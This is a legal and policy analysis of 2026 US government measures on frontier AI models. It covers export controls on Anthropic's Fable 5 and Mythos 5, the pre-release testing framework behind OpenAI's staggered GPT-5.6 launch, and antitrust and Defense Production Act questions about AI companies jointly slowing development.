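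| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The general public | A small group of trusted organizations |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | Organizations on a government-approved list |
| From July 1 | The general public | Approved organizations, with more to follow |

In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick exempted the listed organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls, but only for Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models.

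Anthropic did not sue over the order. It added a new safeguard and promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing for joint research. HSF Kramer concludes that negotiating with regulators may work better than suing them. But a company whose main product is switched off is in a weak position to refuse the government's demands.

### Two accounts of the security problem

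Both sides agree that testers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later identified the testers as researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

The government's account comes mostly from officials' remarks. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the bypass and that officials then asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused, and that the bypass was serious enough to affect the "operability of a cyber weapon". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes another senior official who blamed the company's response to the concerns.

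Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the tester had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. On June 30, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The first statement had not mentioned this. Every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

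Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had compared, while Commerce published no test results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic said that Commerce's AI testing center, CAISI, had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

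The alleged refusal is harder to judge because Anthropic did not address in either statement whether officials had asked for a fix before June 12. Within 18 days, Anthropic had a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. This shows that Anthropic was able to fix the problem, but not whether it had earlier refused to.

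*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another possible reason for the order. According to a single-source report, officials feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern with the company. If the report is accurate, this reason would fit the law Commerce cited better than the bypass does.

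The two sides also seem to have applied different tests. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it gives an adversary something new and controlling it because it has a dangerous ability, whether or not other models have it too. Anthropic's comparison with other models matters under the first test but is almost irrelevant under the second. The first test makes controls rare but requires officials to know what every other model can do. The second is easier to apply and could cover nearly every frontier model.

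Some observers suspected a third motive, which was to punish the company for its dispute with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein noted at the time that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. On the other hand, Commerce lifted the order within three weeks, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next release.

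### The two provisions behind the order

Lutnick relied first on section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a foreign military-intelligence service or support its work. BIS created these controls in its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (January 2021). They cover any item subject to the EAR, so Commerce did not have to use the Diffusion Rule's unenforced entry for model weights.

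The section concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick's order required a license for every foreigner, whatever the country or purpose. The government could argue that a narrower order would not have worked because a spy can easily open an account through a company in a friendly country. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support for a concern about foreign spies. But the law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to impose such a broad license requirement.

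The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 export control act. It lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless calls the government's case persuasive. Export law has long covered software and other intangible technology, and if officials believe foreigners can get dangerous abilities from a model, it is safer to stop access first and argue about the details later. This is a good argument for acting quickly, but it does not settle whether Anthropic was exporting anything, which matters because both provisions apply only to exports and similar transfers.

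### Model weights as controlled technology

Export law applies most easily to model weights. If Anthropic copied Fable 5's weights to a data center in Ireland, it would be sending the whole model abroad. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the weights "the actual technology item".

An export control on Fable 5's weights would have restricted only where Anthropic could copy them and which foreign employees could handle them, so the public could have kept using the model. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix a security problem and would make it harder for American AI companies to recruit abroad.

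Even the deemed export rule for employees may not apply to model weights. It covers technology and source code but not object code, and Mark and Scher compared weights to object code. If a court accepted that comparison, Anthropic would not need a license to share weights with a foreign employee in the United States, although it would still need one to send them abroad.

Commerce would therefore prefer to classify the weights as "technology", which under the EAR means information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify any such item. The letter also named the models themselves, whereas the Diffusion Rule had covered only weights.

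### Dangerous answers as controlled technology

Suppose Fable 5 wrote working code for breaking into a power company's network and sent it to a user in Moscow. Rozenshtein explains that this answer might itself count as technology under the EAR. The regulations already cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks, and the answer could be information needed to develop or use them. Because the user received the answer, Commerce would not have to prove that using a model remotely is an export.

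But this theory covers only dangerous answers, not harmless ones such as a translated restaurant menu. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone build. Commerce would have to argue that a complete ban was a necessary precaution because Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. The case would then depend on the disputed facts about the bypass.

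The theory is also weak when the information is already public, because a model's description of a flaw that anyone can look up would probably not need a license. If Fable 5 revealed only known flaws, as Anthropic said, the government would have to rely on what the model might reveal later. But according to the Harvard essay, BIS has said that potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

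The theory fits Mythos 5 better because that model has fewer safeguards. But only trusted organizations could use it, so a foreign spy was less likely to receive its answers.

### Remote use as an export

The broadest theory is that Anthropic exports a model whenever a foreigner uses it, regardless of what the model outputs. BIS's earlier advice on rented computing supports the opposite view. Companies also relied on that advice for cloud-based software, and Mayer Brown found it still on the BIS website in June 2026.

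A 2016 BIS rule also counts against the theory. Under that rule, a company releases technology only if it reveals the technology to someone, and briefly seeing an item may not be enough. Fable 5 users never see the model's weights, source code or design. The Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat their use of it as a release of the model.

The government could respond that distillation lets a rival gain part of the technology without obtaining the weights. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with great effort, yet the deemed export rule still excludes object code.

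Concern about distillation would justify a narrower order, aimed at customers who send millions of carefully chosen questions and may well be copying the model, rather than at people who want help with an email. The government could have required Anthropic to block suspected Chinese laboratories or limit the number of requests from new accounts.

Reddie explains that officials would want the broader power anyway because access to a capability crosses the border, and a foreign intelligence service may care little who owns the machine if it can use the model for an attack. That is a good reason to change export law, but it does not show that existing law already covers remote use. BIS was more cautious in its November rule on rented chips, which does not treat the rental itself as an export.

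IEEPA can reach services more directly, and the Treasury already uses it to ban some cloud services for Russia. But according to the Harvard essay, IEEPA is an even weaker basis for the June order. The statute exempts informational materials, and the Treasury's sanctions office has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. IEEPA would be more useful against a few named foreign users than against every foreigner.

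### The Remote Access Security Act

On January 12, 2026, five months before the order, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). Rozenshtein says the House thought the bill necessary because export controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over a network. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* also describes the bill as a way to limit foreign access to controlled technology through cloud services.

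The *Remote Access Security Act* would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items, in addition to exports and transfers. It covers a foreign person, in the United States or abroad, who uses a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

The bill would have given the June order a much stronger basis, although Commerce would still have had to show that Fable 5 was an item under its jurisdiction. The bill would also require Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access. A letter to one company might not count as a regulation, so Commerce could perhaps have sent it without telling the committees.

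Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have this power. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive, because a vote by one chamber in 2026 does not determine what Congress meant in 2018, and lawmakers sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it there in August 2026. Senator David McCormick, a Republican, had introduced a companion bill in December 2025, and it went to the same committee, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they become law.

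### Did Commerce have to consult anyone?

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817 before it treated the models as an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence Commerce had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem.

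Section 4817 of the U.S. Code requires the president to work with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments to identify emerging technologies through a regular process that includes public notice and comment. Commerce then controls the identified technologies. The text reproduced by LegalFix specifically allows it to do so by informing a person that a license is required, so the section permits control by is-informed letter. The dispute is over whether Commerce can send such a letter before the process has identified the technology.

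The members' reading of the text is more natural. But the government could argue that an interim control would be almost useless if Commerce first had to wait months for public comments, especially when a company had already released the model.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that is-informed letters, unlike license applications, do not need that review. Press reports had said that Amazon's chief executive raised the problem with the White House, but Kessler said that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call.

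Kessler's answer fits how BIS uses letters under its end-use rules, such as those it sent to Nvidia, but it does not address section 4817, which has its own interagency process. Commerce could stop relying on that section and defend the order under the military-intelligence rule alone, but it would then have to explain why every foreigner posed a military-intelligence risk.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. When a Republican made a similar criticism, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that without broader safety rules for AI, Commerce may have no alternative to one-off orders.

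### Why courts may never decide

Because the 2018 act blocks most lawsuits against BIS, a company cannot simply argue that Commerce ignored the evidence or chose an unreasonable remedy. It could argue that the remote-use theory clearly goes beyond the statute, but a judge who found the law ambiguous might let the order stand.

Anthropic had the most direct reason to sue but chose to negotiate. It had recently filed for a public share offering, and a long court fight would have worried investors. On June 23, one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported.

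Legion argued that the law does not treat access to a cloud-based model as a release of the model's technology. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. The second argument looks weaker, because the exemption for informational materials is in IEEPA and the 2018 export act has no direct equivalent. The government could also say that Anthropic, not Commerce, cut off Legion's American employees. That argument would not work for Legion's Canadian employees, whom the order covered directly.

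Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. Courts usually dismiss a case when there is nothing left for them to stop. The government relied on this principle in a suit over files for 3D-printed guns, *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), after the State Department gave up control over the files' export. Legion could reply that Commerce might issue another order at any time. Kessler gave that argument some support in July when he said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

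Commerce could therefore restrict a model for two or three weeks, get the changes it wanted and withdraw the order before a judge ruled. Other companies might never learn of a similar order. This one became public because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg published the text.

### Other companies, open-weight models and American users

BIS could send the same kind of letter to OpenAI, Google or any other American company that hosts a powerful model. The legal basis would be just as uncertain, but the company would face the same penalties if it misjudged the law. Mayer Brown thinks that providers of AI cybersecurity tools are particularly exposed, since their products find flaws that an attacker could exploit.

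A public rule would be easier to plan for because every developer would know the limits in advance. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list, to publish the technical features that make a model subject to control. But BIS would have to choose those features carefully and keep updating them, which is hard when models improve quickly.

Export controls are much harder to apply to open-weight models. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it ran the model on machines it controlled or rented, but a developer that has posted its weights online cannot recall the copies. BIS could send a letter before the weights are posted, claiming that posting them would be an export, but this would conflict with the EAR's exclusion for published software and invite a free speech challenge.

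The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might itself have relied on this exclusion because so many people used Fable 5. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic had let the public use the software but never given out copies of it.

The government also has little power over equivalent foreign models. Anthropic said that other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws. A BIS letter to an American company could not make Moonshot withdraw its model. If Anthropic was right, the order did little to keep these particular abilities from foreign attackers.

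Export controls cannot directly stop an American in the United States from using an American model, because no foreign person is involved. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect information about users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can check nationality before BIS issues another order, it could keep serving Americans. BIS would then lose its indirect power over domestic use, though it might be more willing to issue an order that affected only foreigners.

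Even a company with no foreign customers might struggle to comply. Lutnick's first letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who needed a license to use the new models. The June 26 relief lifted that requirement only for Mythos 5. A frontier company that depends on foreign researchers could find it very hard to keep improving a model that those researchers were not allowed to use.

Officials may hesitate to issue such orders often because of the effect on foreign customers. HEAL Security reported that the European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory". According to the Congressional Research Service, the sudden loss of the two models renewed other countries' efforts to depend less on American technology.

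## June to December 2026: voluntary testing and antitrust law

Ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, President Trump signed an executive order that invited, but did not require, AI companies to let the government test new models early. But by the end of June, OpenAI was holding back its newest model at the government's request, and critics were calling the arrangement a license in disguise. In September, leaders of the largest AI companies spoke in favor of slowing down together, which raised an antitrust problem because the law limits what rivals may agree on.

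### The order of June 2

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and other agencies 60 days for two tasks.

The agencies first had to develop a classified test of AI models' cybersecurity abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". President Biden's reporting rules used the amount of computing as a threshold, but this order's threshold depends only on cyber ability. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

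The second task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. A bank or a utility could then use the model to fix its own software before attackers get the same model.

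Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to the partners, not before public release as news reports often say, and that the order sets no limit on how long the partners have the model to themselves. A company that follows the framework could therefore keep a model from the public for much longer than 30 days. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

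The order cites only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" as its legal authority. It mentions specific statutes elsewhere, such as those on computer crime, but none that authorizes the government to test models before release. A voluntary program needs little authority, because a company is free to show its product to anyone. Just Security predicts that courts would quickly block a mandatory program that had no plausible basis in statute.

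The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This statement applies only to section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, so it did not stop Commerce from using export controls on June 12. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

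In late June, two White House offices, ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials had not yet finished the framework.

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman had told staff that officials would approve customers case by case (TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*).

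OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company had agreed because this seemed the best route to a broad release within weeks. OpenAI did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from businesses, security teams and foreign partners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce's testing center, CAISI, then ran more tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

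### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and discussed it on August 4 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others. The officials had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right later asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported.

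The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. The two sides reached an agreement that month about which documents the government would look for. On October 30 the government refused to release any of them, a decision that The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* made public in early November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists what the government withheld:

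- the framework itself, seven pages dated July 31
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, including a discussion of legal authority with Justice Department lawyers
- 28 emails and letters, dated June 25 to September 17, telling AI companies which partners could use a covered model before its release

In the emails, the government said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD. This rare hint of how the process works suggests that companies send in customer lists and officials reply with the names they have cleared.

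The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified information. But according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a White House official had told reporters in August that officials would not "broadcast" things just because they were unclassified. An agency can classify a document after someone has requested it, but only under stricter procedures. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding the framework.

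Because the framework's text is secret, outsiders also cannot check whether it covers open-weight models. Under the order, an open-weight model could be covered if it were good enough at hacking. However, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the framework as applying to models whose developers keep their code private.

### Is this a license?

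Commentators of differing politics have claimed that the United States now licenses AI models in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the claim on the day of OpenAI's preview, and *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) followed three days later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case. It argues that officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. In its account, no single step amounts to licensing, but the June 12 order against Anthropic showed every other developer what might happen if it refused. The Center also worries that officials could abuse this power, for example by secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the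 other.

The White House rejects this description. When Axios reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", an official answered that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said that testing is voluntary and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

The White House has a point legally, because a license requirement makes it illegal to act without permission, and no public rule barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. But if OpenAI had done so, Commerce could have responded with an is-informed letter like the one it sent to Anthropic.

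Courts have dealt with informal pressure mainly in free speech cases. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers visited distributors to ask what action they had taken. The Supreme Court held that these practices were unconstitutional censorship, rejecting the commission's argument that it was only giving advice.

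Lower courts now usually look at four factors, which the Supreme Court also used in the *Vullo* case of 2024:

| Factor | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Wording and tone | OpenAI called it a request, but the government's messages are not public |
| Power over the company | The two White House offices cannot license or fine AI developers, but Commerce can restrict their exports |
| Whether the company felt threatened | OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, two weeks after Commerce had forced a rival's models off the market |
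| Mention of consequences | None that is publicly known |

On this evidence, a court would probably conclude that this was a request, mostly because so little of the evidence is public. A single email mentioning export controls could change that conclusion.

It is also unclear who would sue. OpenAI had little reason to, since it wanted good relations with the government and got its broad release within two weeks. A customer who had to wait could sue, but would have to show that the government caused the delay, rather than OpenAI's own judgment. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the plaintiffs said officials had pressured social media companies to remove their posts, and they lost because they could not prove this kind of link. OpenAI's public statement that it acted at the government's request would help the customer prove it. The customer would still have to convince the court that free speech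 rights cover access to a model, which is unsettled.

A challenge under ordinary administrative law would also be difficult, because courts generally review only final agency actions that have legal consequences, and a true request has none. The government can therefore make its requests harder to challenge by keeping them informal.

Companies may also cooperate because they benefit. Just Security argues that the leading developers help write the rules and gain a privileged position, while smaller competitors struggle to catch up. The Brennan Center notes that a developer could apparently release a model over officials' objections, but would risk legal and financial retaliation. If a company does this, it will become clearer how voluntary the system is.

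### Antitrust as a government tool

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the antitrust laws, which bar companies from agreeing to restrain trade, monopolizing a market by unfair means or carrying out mergers that would substantially reduce competition. They can sue an AI company, settle with it or take no action. In November 2024, for example, the Justice Department asked the judge in its case over Google's search monopoly to make Google sell its AI investments, including a stake in Anthropic. The department dropped that demand in March 2025 and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

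Antitrust law is poorly suited to security aims, which is partly why Fischer and colleagues ranked it so low. A court asks whether a company has harmed competition, so the government cannot win by showing that the company's models are dangerous or that the company works too closely with China. Since 1974, a judge has also had to find that any settlement of a Justice Department civil antitrust suit is in the public interest, after the public has had 60 days to comment.

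Declining to sue is easier for the government, because a court will not order it to bring a case. In 1949 the Justice Department sued the telephone company AT&T to make it sell its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, which did important military work. The Defense Department asked for a delay during the Korean War and later argued against a breakup. Under the 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, and stay out of most other businesses. Security concerns protected the company from a breakup, while the patent terms helped other firms build an electronics industry. The Defense Department objected again in 1981, during a later antitrust case, but the Justice Department continued and broke up AT&T.

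### When companies want to cooperate

The same laws can discourage AI companies from working together on safety. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal almost automatically. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Joint safety testing would normally be judged under the rule of reason. Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC confirm this in guidance.

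An agreement to slow down is riskier because it looks like a limit on output. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers for agreeing to delay the introduction of pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it thought low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that companies cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, and the main argument for a joint AI slowdown is close to that.

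*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust suits may deter companies even from joint testing and sharing information. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without a special exemption, so this fear should not be exaggerated. But the rules have become less clear, because the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to include safe harbors for AI safety and cybersecurity work, meaning kinds of cooperation that they promise not to challenge.

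A 2015 law already gives companies a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats and defenses. The government relies on that law's protections for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that it set up under the June order. The exemption would not cover an agreement to slow down, and it lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing their progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim the leaders' statements formed an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable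 (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Antitrust law generally protects such requests.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be showing that the leaders made an agreement, because rivals can publicly support the same idea without promising one another anything. The plaintiffs point to the timing and to a July statement in which senior employees of several companies wrote of "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They will also have to show that some company slowed down because of the agreement and that subscribers lost something as a result.

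Amodei had foreseen the legal risk and, in his essay, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. He said officials would not have to join the talks. Huamani reported that Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. Both could be right, since companies can do a lot of testing together under current law but would take a much greater legal risk if they agreed on a pause.

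A Justice Department promise not to sue would not solve this problem, because customers can bring their own suits and collect three times their losses. Guidance from regulators would not prevent these suits either, although it may influence judges.

Guidance can still make it easier for lawyers to advise companies. *The Prompt*, a series from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, puts questions to a panel that includes senior enforcers from seven administrations. When it asked about general guidelines on cooperation between companies, several experts began by calling for the return of safe harbors.

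### How section 708 works

Section 708 of the DPA offers protection that a waiver cannot, because it gives companies a defense against private lawsuits as well as government ones. It is also one of the few parts of the act that never expire. The process has five main steps:

1. The president finds that conditions exist that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". He can delegate the rest of the process to a senior official, such as a cabinet secretary.
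2. The official gets the attorney general's approval and consults the companies. Representatives of the Justice Department and the FTC must attend the meetings where the companies draft the agreement, and a government official chairs them.
3. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the same purpose, and publish that finding.
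4. The companies carry out the agreement under active government supervision. They keep records for officials to inspect, and officials may attend their meetings.
5. If someone sues under federal antitrust law or a similar state law, a company can defend itself by proving that it followed the rules and stayed within the agreement. The defense fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law.

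Each agreement lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it. For decades officials used the section mainly to arrange commercial shipping for the military. An agreement on making and distributing medical supplies for the COVID-19 pandemic took effect in August 2020, about three months after a public meeting to draft it. In 2025 the Energy Department used the section to bring nuclear fuel companies together.

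### A joint agreement to pace training

Suppose four frontier companies want to promise that none of them will start a larger training run until outside testers have examined its latest model.

The president could probably make the first finding, because the act defines national defense broadly. Showing that the agreement helps to provide for the national defense would be harder, since it would delay a technology the military wants, whereas earlier agreements made ships or medical supplies easier to obtain. Officials could argue that safer models serve the military better than models delivered sooner, but the Pentagon might reply that a delay would help China.

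The attorney general's finding may be the hardest step. Sharing test results would restrict competition less than a joint pause, so the companies would have to explain why sharing results would not be enough. Their best argument is that a company may be unable to afford to stop alone, even if it finds a danger.

The agreement would need precise terms, such as how large a run must be, who does the testing and how long it may take. A company that privately agreed with a rival to raise prices during the pause would have no protection. Section 708 would not protect statements made before the process began, including what the companies' leaders said on September 12. It also gives no defense against foreign competition authorities, such as the European Commission.

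Because the attorney general must publish the finding and Congress gets a copy of the agreement, the public would probably learn more about such a pause than it has about the August testing framework. But section 708 does not let the government force anyone to join. An American company that stayed out could continue training, as could any company in China.
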